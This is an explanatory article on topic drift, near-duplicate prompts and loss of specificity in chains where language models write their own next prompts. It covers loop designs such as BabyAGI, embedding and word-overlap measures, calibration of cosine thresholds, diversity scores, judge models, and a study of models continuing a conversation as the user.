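# Topic drift and near-duplicate prompts when language models prompt themselves

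## What a self-prompting chain is and how it can fail

A self-prompting chain is a run in which a language model's output supplies its next prompt, with no human input after the start. A person types one question, called the seed question. A short program sends it to the model, collects the answer, asks the model for another question, and sends that question back, repeating the loop until it reaches a limit on steps or money. Such chains let people explore a subject without thinking of every question themselves. Many agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions, run the same loop.

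Three faults recur in these chains. Topic drift occurs when prompts move further in meaning from the seed question. A near-duplicate prompt repeats an earlier request, in the same or different words. Loss of specificity occurs when prompts no longer include the names, numbers, conditions and other details that narrowed the request.

### One step, repeated

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes the repeated step as

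a(t+1) = LLM(P(a(t)))

Here t counts the steps and a(t) is the text at step t, so a(0) is the seed question. P is a template that wraps this text in a prompt. It contains the standing instruction, which is fixed text that tells the model at every step how to produce the next prompt. In one of Tacheny's examples, the template puts "Rewrite the following" before the current text. LLM stands for the model generating new text from the completed prompt. That new text, a(t+1), becomes the input to the next step.

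After the first step, a(0) no longer appears on the right-hand side. The tenth prompt is then connected to the seed question only through what remains of it in the ninth, unless the template repeats the question or the program stores it and puts it back.

The LLM part of the formula involves chance. A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token represents about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random this pick is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. According to Google Cloud's *Generative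 AI glossary*, low settings give predictable text, while high settings give more varied text that may be less coherent. At any setting above zero, the same a(t) can lead to different next prompts, so two runs from the same seed question can diverge at any step.

Some models no longer have a temperature setting, which seems the obvious one to adjust when a chain repeats itself. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Near-duplicate prompts can also be confused with repetition inside a single answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) deals with models that cycle through the same text within one answer, and cites 2020 work by Holtzman and colleagues showing that low temperature can make text generic and repetitive. A chain can contain near-duplicate prompts even when every answer,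 read alone, is fluent and never repeats a sentence.

Each round of a question-and-answer chain needs two calls to the model, one to answer and one to ask the next question. Tacheny calls a loop that uses several templates in sequence a composite loop, and one that uses a single template a singular loop. Haldar's *GPT Monologues* describes a simple question-and-answer chain run on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and withdrew from its API in October 2026. After each answer, the program sent an instruction that referred to the text above and included the question "what is one follow-on question that would help me learn about this topic?" The model had to reply with only the new question, so that the program could submit it as the next prompt in the same chat. The sample run was about Dylan Thomas's poem "Do not go gentle into that good night". Haldar, who claims no training in literature,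 thought the result was a decent exposition.

That was a demonstration with one published run and no measurements. The instruction doesn't name the topic. It says only "this topic", which means whatever the text above is about, and after twenty rounds the model has written most of that text itself.

### The main forms

Question chains like this one are the simplest form. Task-list agents keep a queue of jobs, and the model adds new jobs as it finishes old ones. Continuous agents with memory run in cycles, and the note they write at the end of each cycle starts the next. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents of this kind that had no task. Search agents write a query, read the results and write another query. Automated research loops propose an idea, test it and use the result to propose the next. Some models write questions, attempt them and train on the attempts,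 so the loop changes the model as well as the prompts.

These forms differ in how much information they receive from outside the model. A closed loop receives none, and a question chain without search is a closed loop. So is the basic set-up in *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), which also removes the standing instruction. A base model, one trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, gets an opening premise and then only its own output. A search agent, however, reads pages that other people wrote. Most experiments on drift and repetition study forms other than the plain question chain, and there appears to be no controlled study of all three faults in that plain form. Findings about search agents may not hold for a chain like Haldar's.

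Task-list agents first brought self-prompting to a wide public in the spring of 2023. Kahn (2023) traces their origins in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT online on March 30. Its description on the Python package index, *Auto-GPT*, says it chains together a model's "thoughts" to reach whatever goal the user sets. In Seattle, the venture investor Yohei Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether the whole process could run by itself, which led him to write BabyAGI in 105 lines of code. His first version only wrote text, but other developers soon added the ability to act on the internet. Kahn lists expense among the dangers, since every call costs money and a loop may never stop.

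BabyAGI's README file, *babyagi*, describes the loop. The program takes the first task from the list, sends it to the model with the overall objective, and stores the result in a database. Then it asks the model for new tasks, has the model put the list in order, and starts again. The prompt used to request new tasks, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces in code, describes the model as a "task creation AI" working from the latest result. It contains the objective, the last result, the task that produced it and the current list. So BabyAGI, unlike Haldar's chain, includes its starting point in the prompt every time. But the prompt doesn't include a full record of finished tasks. Once a task has left the list and a newer result has replaced its own, nothing in this prompt shows that the program has already done it.

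Users of Auto-GPT soon met two of the three faults. *On AutoGPT*, an early commentary, passes on a warning that somebody has to watch the program in case it gets stuck in a loop, and reports a common complaint that it loses focus. The commentary calls the looping easy to fix, but in late 2025 agents built on small models were still repeating tasks they had set themselves, for reasons that have much to do with memory.

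### What a loop carries forward

A language model keeps nothing between calls. *Position* (2025), a paper on how agents built from language models differ from traditional ones, calls this statelessness, meaning that each query and response stands alone unless the program puts earlier text back in. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only its context, which is the text the program gives it at that step, including any history the loop keeps. The designer of a chain therefore decides what the context includes about the run so far, and has roughly four choices.

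The simplest design passes on only the last output, so each response becomes the next prompt. DayByDayBy's *repetiprompter*, a hobby tool for studying how models break down in such loops, starts from this design. It takes little compute, and it makes the formula above exactly true. But the model has no way to avoid repeating a question from three steps ago, because it has no record of asking it. A detail that drops out of one output is also lost unless the model happens to produce it again. The tool has an option to reinsert a prompt at random intervals, which is one way to restore some of the earlier context.

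Keeping the full history avoids both problems for a while. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that in ordinary chat use, every earlier turn stays in the context, so the total grows linearly. If each round of question and answer adds 500 tokens, the transcript is 50,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the model has processed about 2.5 million because each round starts by reading everything before it. At 400 rounds the transcript fills a 200,000-token window, the limit Anthropic gave in 2025. Million-token windows now exist, and would fill at round 2,000. When the window is full, some chat programs discard the oldest text first, which in a self-prompting chain is the seed question.

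The program can instead replace the history with a summary. This keeps the context short and can keep the seed question in view, but it relies on the model to predict which details will matter later. If the summary contains "discussed fermentation times" but not the times themselves, a later prompt may well repeat a question about them.

The last choice is to store past results outside the context and retrieve a few when they seem relevant. Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. In LangChain's version of BabyAGI, each list has 1,536 numbers. If each list is pictured as an arrow from a common origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in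 opposite directions. The program embeds the current prompt and looks for stored texts with high similarity to it. A past result can help only if it was stored and the search finds it.

The first of those conditions is easy to break. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to set its own tasks and to read and write files. Its short-term memory held all messages from the current run and was erased before the next. Its long-term memory was a file, and the agent decided what to write there. Sometimes it completed a task but recorded nothing, or only the result, and then set itself the same task in the next run. Tasks varied most across runs when the instructions encouraged the agent to store the task, action and outcome together. These are qualitative observations of one small model, without counts, so they show that a missing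 record can make a chain repeat itself, but not how much of the repetition came from memory.

### The three faults in one invented chain

The following made-up chain starts from a practical question about pickling. The last three columns compare each new prompt with what came before.

| Step | Prompt | Topic drift | Near-duplicate | Loss of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | How much salt do I need to ferment 1 kg of whole cucumbers in 2 litres of water at 18 °C? | – | – | – |
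| 1 | How many days will 1 kg of whole cucumbers take to turn sour in 2 litres of this brine at 18 °C? | no | no | no |
| 2 | If I keep 1 kg of whole cucumbers in 2 litres of the brine at 18 °C, how long until they are sour? | no | yes, of 1 | no |
| 3 | How does salt affect the fermentation of vegetables? | no | no | yes |
| 4 | How much tax did the government of British India charge on a maund of salt in 1930? | yes | no | no |
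| 5 | Why has salt mattered so much in history? | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | What made salt so important to past societies? | yes | yes, of 5 | yes |

Each prompt in this chain follows reasonably from the text just before it, so the drift shows only when the prompts are compared with the seed. Suppose the answer to prompt 2 ends with a general remark about how salt holds back unwanted bacteria, and prompt 3 takes up that remark. The answer to prompt 3 mentions that salt's use as a preservative once made it worth taxing, and prompt 4 asks about a tax (a maund is a South Asian unit of weight).

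Prompts 2, 3 and 4 each have only one of the three faults. Prompt 2 stays on the subject and keeps every quantity, but it is a near-duplicate, so its answer will add nothing. Prompt 3 is new and still about salt and fermentation, but it drops the cucumbers, the weights and the temperature, so its answer will be of little use to somebody pickling at home. Prompt 4 is new and as specific as the seed, because it names a place, a year and a unit. It replaces the seed's details with others, so it counts as drift and not as loss of specificity. A program that checked only for names and numbers would not detect the drift.

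The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. A broader question is usually further from the seed in meaning, so embeddings would probably show a little drift at prompt 3 too. Whether drift is a fault depends on what the person wanted, since someone hoping for a broad survey of the subject might welcome prompt 4.

Near-duplicates can be hard to detect. Prompts 5 and 6 have almost no words in common, so a search for matching words would miss the repeat, but their embeddings should be close together. Embeddings can also make different questions look like duplicates. If the temperature in prompt 2 had been 28 °C instead of 18 °C, the prompt would have been a new question with a different answer, but its embedding would hardly have changed.

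## How drift and near-duplicates are measured and detected

Most ways of detecting drift and repetition compare the embedding of a new prompt with the embedding of an older one. Let e(t) be the embedding of the prompt at step t, so that e(0) belongs to the seed question. The cosine similarity of two embeddings x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

where x · y is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |x| is the length of x. A program that watches a chain needs three readings at each step:

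- Similarity to the seed, cos(e(t), e(0)). It falls as the chain drifts.
- Similarity to the previous prompt, cos(e(t), e(t−1)). It rises towards 1 when the chain stalls.
- Highest similarity to any earlier prompt, the maximum of cos(e(t), e(i)) over all i < t. It is close to 1 when the chain returns to something it has already asked, however long ago.

Some papers instead report a distance, usually 1 − cos, which runs from 0 to 2. *SAHOO* (2026), which measures how far a self-improving model's responses have moved from a baseline response, halves this distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.54 is a distance of 0.46 on the first scale and 0.23 on the second, so anyone who reuses a paper's threshold also needs its formula.

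### A chain that drifts and then stalls

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measurements behave. In this example, each prompt is an arrow on a flat page. The seed points at 0 degrees, the next four prompts point at 25, 50, 55 and 57 degrees, and the sixth points at 24 degrees.

| Prompt | Angle | To the seed | To the previous prompt | Highest with any earlier prompt |
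|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 0° | – | – | – |
| 1 | 25° | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 55° | 0.57 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 57° | 0.54 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 24° | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.9998 |

The chain drifts up to prompt 2. Its similarity to the seed falls to 0.64, but each prompt still has a similarity of 0.91 to the one before, so a program that compared only neighbouring prompts would find nothing unusual. The chain then stalls when prompts 3 and 4 closely copy prompt 2, and similarity to the previous prompt rises above 0.99. Similarity to the seed hardly changes at this point, so somebody watching only that number might think the chain had stabilised.

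Prompt 5 is only one degree away from prompt 1 and effectively repeats it, but only the last column shows this. Otherwise, prompt 5 looks like a recovery, because it is close to the seed again and clearly different from prompt 4.

Similarity to the seed measures how far a prompt has drifted, but not in which direction. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, two prompts that each have a similarity of 0.54 to the seed may be unrelated to each other.

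### Tests that compare words

Tests that compare the words themselves need less computation. The simplest checks for an exact match after removing differences in capitals, spacing and format. *DeLoop* (2026), which covers tool-calling agents, counts a step as a repeat if both the call and its result match those of any earlier step. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, and got the same coordinates each time. Including the result makes sense for tools, because an agent that checks a page twice may find new content the second time. But in a question chain, a model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so the test has to use the prompts alone.

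Other tests allow partial matches. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, combines the shares of one text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the other. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

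These tests can miss that "What causes coral bleaching?" and "Why do corals bleach?" ask for the same thing. They can also treat "Which drugs raise blood pressure?" and "Which drugs lower blood pressure?" as near-duplicates, although the two ask for opposite things.

| Test | Coral pair (same meaning) | Blood pressure pair (opposite meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0/8 = 0 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
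| Words to substitute | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 0.8 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 |

A detector based on Jaccard similarity, edit distance or ROUGE-L would miss the real duplicate and might well delete a new question. BLEU gives zero for both pairs for a technical reason. It multiplies the four shares together, and the blood pressure questions have no three-word sequence in common. Many programs add a small correction to avoid this, but BLEU is still a poor fit for prompts of five or six words. (Some training methods nevertheless use it to penalise repeated questions.)

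*The cognitive companion* (2026) measures looping in agents by the Jaccard similarity of consecutive reasoning steps, and calls this a conservative lower bound on repetition in meaning. The measure does miss reworded repeats, but it isn't always a lower bound, because word overlap can be high without any repetition in meaning, as in the blood pressure pair. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) warns that word overlap can also overestimate drift by flagging harmless paraphrases. For this reason, *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), a study of two models in conversation, reports Jaccard and BLEU-based distances alongside cosine distance.

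### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Embeddings handle the coral pair much better, but their scores are hard to interpret because even unrelated texts can have a high cosine, and how high depends on the model. This happens because trained models' embeddings lie in a narrow cone. If they were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0, give or take about 0.04 for an embedding of 768 numbers.

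Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosine scores from six widely used embedding models with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1, for 1,379 sentence pairs. The pairs that one model scored near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763, while those that another model scored near 0.8 averaged 0.189. People rated 24.5% of all pairs at 0.8 or more, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of all pairs, depending on the model. The cosine values themselves are therefore arbitrary, although all six models ranked the pairs in roughly the order people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86.

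The remedy is to calibrate the score, as one would a thermometer. Tacheny took 5,749 other rated pairs and fitted, for each embedding model, an increasing function from cosine to human rating. The simplest of the three functions tested is an S-shaped curve,

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where s is the cosine, a controls how far the curve stretches the model's crowded band of scores, and b shifts the band up or down. Because g always increases, the order of the pairs stays the same, and nobody has to recompute any embeddings.

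Calibration made thresholds far more comparable across models. With raw scores and a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73%, depending on the model. With calibrated scores, it was between 79% and 86% for every model, so people still rated roughly one accepted pair in six below 0.8. Calibration also preserves the order of a model's scores, so it can't correct pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If a model scores the raise and lower questions as more similar than the two coral questions, the calibrated scores will keep that order.

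Calibration also depends on the ratings used to fit it. When Tacheny applied the same calibration functions to two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, the calibrated scores were too low. For the model with the most accurate raw scores, calibration raised the average error from about 0.04 to about 0.11 on one dataset and 0.14 on the other. For a question chain, the useful rating is whether one answer would serve for both prompts, but people rating general similarity don't judge that. A chain's designer would do better to label a few hundred pairs of prompts from trial runs than to use a published calibration curve.

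Choosing a threshold also means trading missed duplicates against false alarms, where new questions are flagged as duplicates. In the loop experiments described earlier, Tacheny derived a calibrated cut-off of about 0.65 by requiring that at least 95% of the pairs people found highly similar pass it. This limits missed duplicates to about one in twenty but doesn't limit false alarms. A higher cut-off suits anyone who would rather keep a few repeated questions than lose new ones.

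### Measuring a whole run

A run can also become narrow without any two prompts being near-duplicates, and only measures that compare many prompts together can detect this. Tacheny defines one such measure, dispersion, as the largest distance between any prompt in a group and the group's average direction. For the first five prompts in the worked example (with plain cosine in place of calibrated similarity), the average direction is about 38 degrees and the dispersion is 0.21. For prompts 2, 3 and 4 alone, the dispersion is 0.002. Since dispersion depends only on the furthest prompt, one odd question can give a narrow run a high dispersion.

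Another measure is the number of active clusters, meaning those that have gained a prompt recently. The program puts prompts in the same cluster when their similarity exceeds a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.95, the first five prompts form three clusters, with the third, fourth and fifth prompts all in one. The count depends heavily on the settings. When Tacheny raised the permitted dispersion from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3, the number of clusters in a single rewriting run fell from five to two to one.

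The Vendi Score avoids the need for a cut-off. *The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows an idea from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. For n prompts, the program fills a table K with the similarity of every pair, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues of the result, which are numbers that show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. They add up to 1. If they are λ₁ to λₙ, then

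Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Take three prompts, two of them identical and the third unrelated to either. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89, slightly less than two different prompts. Three identical prompts would score 1, and three unrelated ones would score 3. In the worked example, the first five prompts score 1.48 and the last three of them score 1.02. (Arrows on a flat page can't score more than 2.)

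The most common measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of prompts, but it can mislead badly. Suppose a run of twenty prompts contains ten copies of one question and ten copies of an unrelated one. If the distance is 0 between copies and 1 between the two questions, the average is 0.53, because 100 of the 190 pairs join different questions. That average suggests plenty of variety. The Vendi Score is 2, which matches the number of distinct questions, and the average distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour is 0, because every prompt has an exact copy.

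This weakness also appears in tests on real text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by diversity. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were. They advise against average pairwise distance. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, had the best average rank correlation, 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. To detect a change in the number of topics, they recommend measures including the average distance to the nearest neighbour, which is close to the third reading above. Their results varied with the embedding model, and a set of 10,000 sentences is very different from a chain of 50 prompts, so the exact ranking of the measures may not carry over.

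Distinguishing narrowing from drift requires more than one measure. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that talked to one another without a task. They embedded each block of ten rounds and measured its distance from the first block and from the previous one. They also calculated a Vendi Score for the individual messages within each block. If the distance from the first block levels off while the Vendi Score falls, they call it narrowing and not simply drift. They also compared separate runs at the same point to see whether they end up in the same region of meaning.

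Their work also shows that such scores can be misleading. One method they tried, training a model for diverse output, made separate runs significantly less alike. But when they read the transcripts, they found that the runs had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text, with each run repeating something different. Reading some of the prompts is therefore worthwhile whatever the score.

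### Asking a model to judge

A judge model can answer questions that no formula covers, such as whether one answer would serve for both prompts. The judge in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) receives an agent's original task and one step of its work, and must answer yes or no to whether the step is aligned with the task and give a short reason. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) gives the judge a full record of a run and asks for the numbers of the steps at which the agent was stuck. An agent counts as stuck if it takes several steps without meaningful progress, which could happen even if every step were different.

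*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares blocks of steps, which can reveal cycles that comparing consecutive prompts would miss. For example, a chain that alternates between two questions never repeats the previous prompt, but each block of two prompts repeats the block before it. The comparison can use either a similarity threshold or a judge model.

Whether a judge detects drift also depends on what it reads. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) argues for examining the whole sequence of prompt, response and next prompt, because an output can look plausible after it has lost its connection with what came before. For example, a judge that read only an excellent answer about the history of salt taxes would find no fault in it, even if the question had nothing to do with the earlier prompts.

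When a task has a correct answer, drift can instead be defined by results. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied debates between several agents and scored the group's answer after every round. Their FOCUS measure is the change in score from one round to the next. They count a debate as having problem drift if these changes add up to a negative total, which means the last score is lower than the first. FOCUS doesn't work for an open-ended question chain, which has no correct answer to score. It also differs from a measure of topic drift, because in summarising, paraphrasing and translation tasks, many of the losses built up from small changes of wording while the agents stayed on the subject. To detect drift during a debate, when the right answer is unknown, Becker and colleagues used a judge model that compares the solutions from two consecutive turns.

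Judges disagree with one another, though. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on thirteen measures, with identical instructions. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but much lower for some other measures, and the models' stated confidence did not indicate which scores were reliable. The seven were inexpensive models available in November 2025; newer and stronger models agreed more closely, but a substantial gap remained. Drift scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable, and changing judges mid-experiment could look like a change in the chain.

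### Measuring specificity

Loss of specificity is the hardest of the three faults to measure. One of Boustanifar and Mansouri's measures divides the number of specific words by the total number of words. Specific words are names of people, organisations and places, as well as dates, durations, percentages and sums of money. This measure has the most explicit rule of the thirteen but produced the lowest agreement, with an average correlation of 0.23. Language models appear to count such words unreliably. A conventional program that tags names and numbers would at least give the same count every time.

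The result also depends on which categories are counted. The pickling question in the invented chain specifies 1 kg, 2 litres and 18 °C, but the list was designed for company reports and includes none of these. The question about the salt tax contains a place and a date, which the list does include, so by this measure the chain became more specific when it left the subject.

Word rarity is an older idea. *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity* (2016) uses inverse document frequency,

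idf(w) = log(N / n(w))

where N is the number of sentences in a large collection and n(w) is the number that contain the word w. In a collection of a million sentences, a word found in 100,000 of them scores 2.3 (with natural logarithms), and a word found in 100 scores 9.2. The specificity of a sentence is the average over its words. *EvalAgent* (2025) takes the rarest word instead of the average, which stops common words from diluting the score. But a prompt can then lose three of its four details without any change in the score, as long as the rarest word stays.

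*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that, within the core vocabulary, models used rarer words on average than people did, but they used a narrower range of specialised terms. If a chain starts from a human question, its rarity score could therefore change at the first step simply because a model is now writing.

Some programs learn to predict specificity from sentences that people have labelled. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) tested two of them on Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. The rank correlation between the two programs ranged from −0.07 to 0.51, depending on the text. One of them, SpeciTeller, had correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 with human labels in two samples of 40 sentences, but the three people who supplied the labels often disagreed. In all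 four sets of text, SpeciTeller's scores rose with sentence length but fell as average word rarity rose, although word rarity is also an accepted sign of specificity.

Differences in any of these scores could plausibly be due to text length. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) reports that word count alone has a correlation of 0.45 to 0.68 with human ratings of specificity in tweets, reviews and news. The paper's own measure is narrower and scores only how broad or fine the things named in a text are, with higher scores for broader terms. It uses an embedding space in which general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. Given two terms of different breadth from a test set, the measure put them in the right order 84% of the time, compared with 77% for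 GPT-4.1 mini and 50% for word count, which is no better than chance.

Granuscore would be suited to detecting a change from "cucumbers" to "vegetables". It might miss the loss of a condition, because a sentence can gain or lose descriptive detail while the things it names stay equally broad. None of these measures has been tested on prompts from a self-prompting chain. For a chain with a practical seed question, the most direct check may be to list the details in the seed and count how many of them each new prompt still contains. The check would have to allow for details the chain has good reason to drop, such as the temperature once that question is settled.

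### A detector for a running chain

These methods can be combined into a procedure that first runs the tests that take little compute, then uses the judge model only for unclear cases. The procedure below is a synthesis and has not been tested as a whole.

1. Before the run, label pairs of prompts from trial runs by whether one answer would serve for both. Use them to choose a duplicate cut-off for the embedding model. Choose a lower cut-off for drift by reading prompts at different distances from the seed.
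2. List the names, numbers and conditions in the seed question.
3. At each step, remove capitals and punctuation from the new prompt and look for an exact match among all earlier prompts.
4. If there is none, embed the prompt and calculate the three readings.
5. If the highest similarity to an earlier prompt passes the duplicate cut-off, compare the numbers, names and opposites (such as raise and lower) in the two prompts. Send the pair to a judge model if the result is unclear.
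6. Report a stall if the similarity to the previous prompt passes the cut-off at two steps in a row. Report drift if the similarity to the seed stays below the drift cut-off for several steps.
7. Check which details from the seed remain.
8. Every ten prompts, calculate the Vendi Score of the latest ten and compare it with the first ten.

The two-step wait comes from *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), which studied a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. The loop stops when the distance between consecutive drafts, 1 − cos, stays below 0.06 for two rounds. When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft. Distances usually shrank as the rounds went on, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs, so one small distance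 is weak evidence that the drafts have settled. In the two-dimensional example, the rule would report a stall at prompt 4.

Shrivastava's figures also show why the judge should come last. A version of the loop that consulted a judge at every round used 129% more tokens than simply running all six rounds. Embedding comparisons, by contrast, take almost no compute, and comparing every prompt in a chain of 1,000 with all the earlier ones requires only 499,500 comparisons.

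Long chains make false matches more likely in the third reading. Suppose a cut-off wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of different questions. If the errors are independent, a new prompt compared with 50 earlier prompts has about a 5% chance of at least one false match, and a prompt compared with 500 has about a 39% chance. The cut-off for the highest similarity should therefore be stricter than the cut-off for a single pair, or the second check in step 5 has to catch more false matches.

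Published detectors use very different rules. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) stop after too many identical actions. *CANDID* (2026), for agents that operate a computer through its screen, looks for similar actions in a short window and then asks a model to confirm that the agent is looping. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government AI safety bodies from several countries used two separate tests on agents attempting cybersecurity tasks.

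| Source | Kind of loop | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| *DeLoop* | Tool-using agent | Same call and same result as any earlier step |
| *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* | Web agent | Same action more than three times on the same page state |
| *CANDID* | Computer-use agent | Three similar actions close together, within a window of five, then confirmation by a model |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Cybersecurity agent | Repetitive action: same tool and same arguments for three or more turns in a row |
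| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Cybersecurity agent | Stagnant reasoning: Jaccard similarity above 75% between consecutive reasoning steps |
| Shrivastava | Drafting and criticism | Cosine distance below 0.06 for two rounds |
| Tacheny | Rewriting | Calibrated similarity of at least 0.8 between neighbours, with limited dispersion |

A Jaccard threshold of 75% allows fewer word differences in short texts than in long ones. Two reasoning steps with 100 distinct words each can differ in up to 14 of those words and still count as near-duplicates. If two questions have seven distinct words each, changing one word lowers the score to exactly 75%, and the pair no longer counts because the score must be above the threshold. A rule that works for paragraphs of reasoning would therefore find little in a chain of short questions except questions made of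 the same words.

The two tests in the international exercise also gave different results for the same agents. One model showed repetitive action in 12.4% of its runs and stagnant reasoning in 3.6%. The other model's rates were 28.9% and 55.3%. Repetitive action was more common than stagnant reasoning in the first model but less common in the second, so neither test is just a stricter version of the other, and an agent's "repetition rate" means little without the rule used to measure it.

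## What a model writes when it must supply the next prompt

Developers train chat models mainly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but a self-prompting chain also needs the user's side. A program can open a new user turn and let the model continue the transcript as the user, or it can leave the model in its usual role and ask it to write a question. Most chains, including Haldar's, use the second method. The first is still worth studying because it shows what a model writes when nothing tells it to ask a question.

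### Continuing as the user

Markers in a chat transcript show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had a model answer a question, added the marker that opens a user's turn, and let the same model continue. They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download: eight from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and GLM-4.7. Their 2,806 starting questions came from five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and IFBench (tasks with precise instructions).

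A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether each user turn was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. Its decisions matched those of human reviewers 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.726 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The judge and the reviewers agreed on the exact type of turn only 58.5% of the time, so the breakdown of failures is less reliable than the overall rates.

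At temperature 0, GSM8K accuracy rose from 41.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 96.8% for the largest, but the rate of genuine follow-ups on the same problems never exceeded 1%. Higher temperatures produced more genuine follow-ups, though larger models did not always produce more than smaller ones.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 0 | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 1.0 | Follow-ups on GPQA Diamond, temperature 0 | Follow-ups on GPQA Diamond, temperature 1.0 |
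|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% | 35.4% |

The models could therefore produce follow-ups, but a follow-up was rarely the most likely continuation. The gpt-oss models, by contrast, already produced follow-ups to 17–21% of GPQA Diamond questions at temperature 0, and the smaller one reached 47% at temperature 1.0. On GSM8K, however, the larger one produced follow-ups to only 0.1% of questions, even at temperature 1.0.

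Qwen3.5-27B was given a problem about a man who arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, and correctly answered that he lost to four. Then, writing the next turn as the user, it failed by copying the original problem character for character, as it did throughout GSM8K at temperature 0. A chain that passes on only the last output would repeat the same question at every step.

Qwen3.5-9B wrote a much better user turn after a calculation about an astronaut travelling from the Large Magellanic Cloud. The turn included a statement that the problem had not given the distance to Earth, and the question, "How did you determine the distance used in your calculation?" This question stays on the subject and concerns a gap in the answer.

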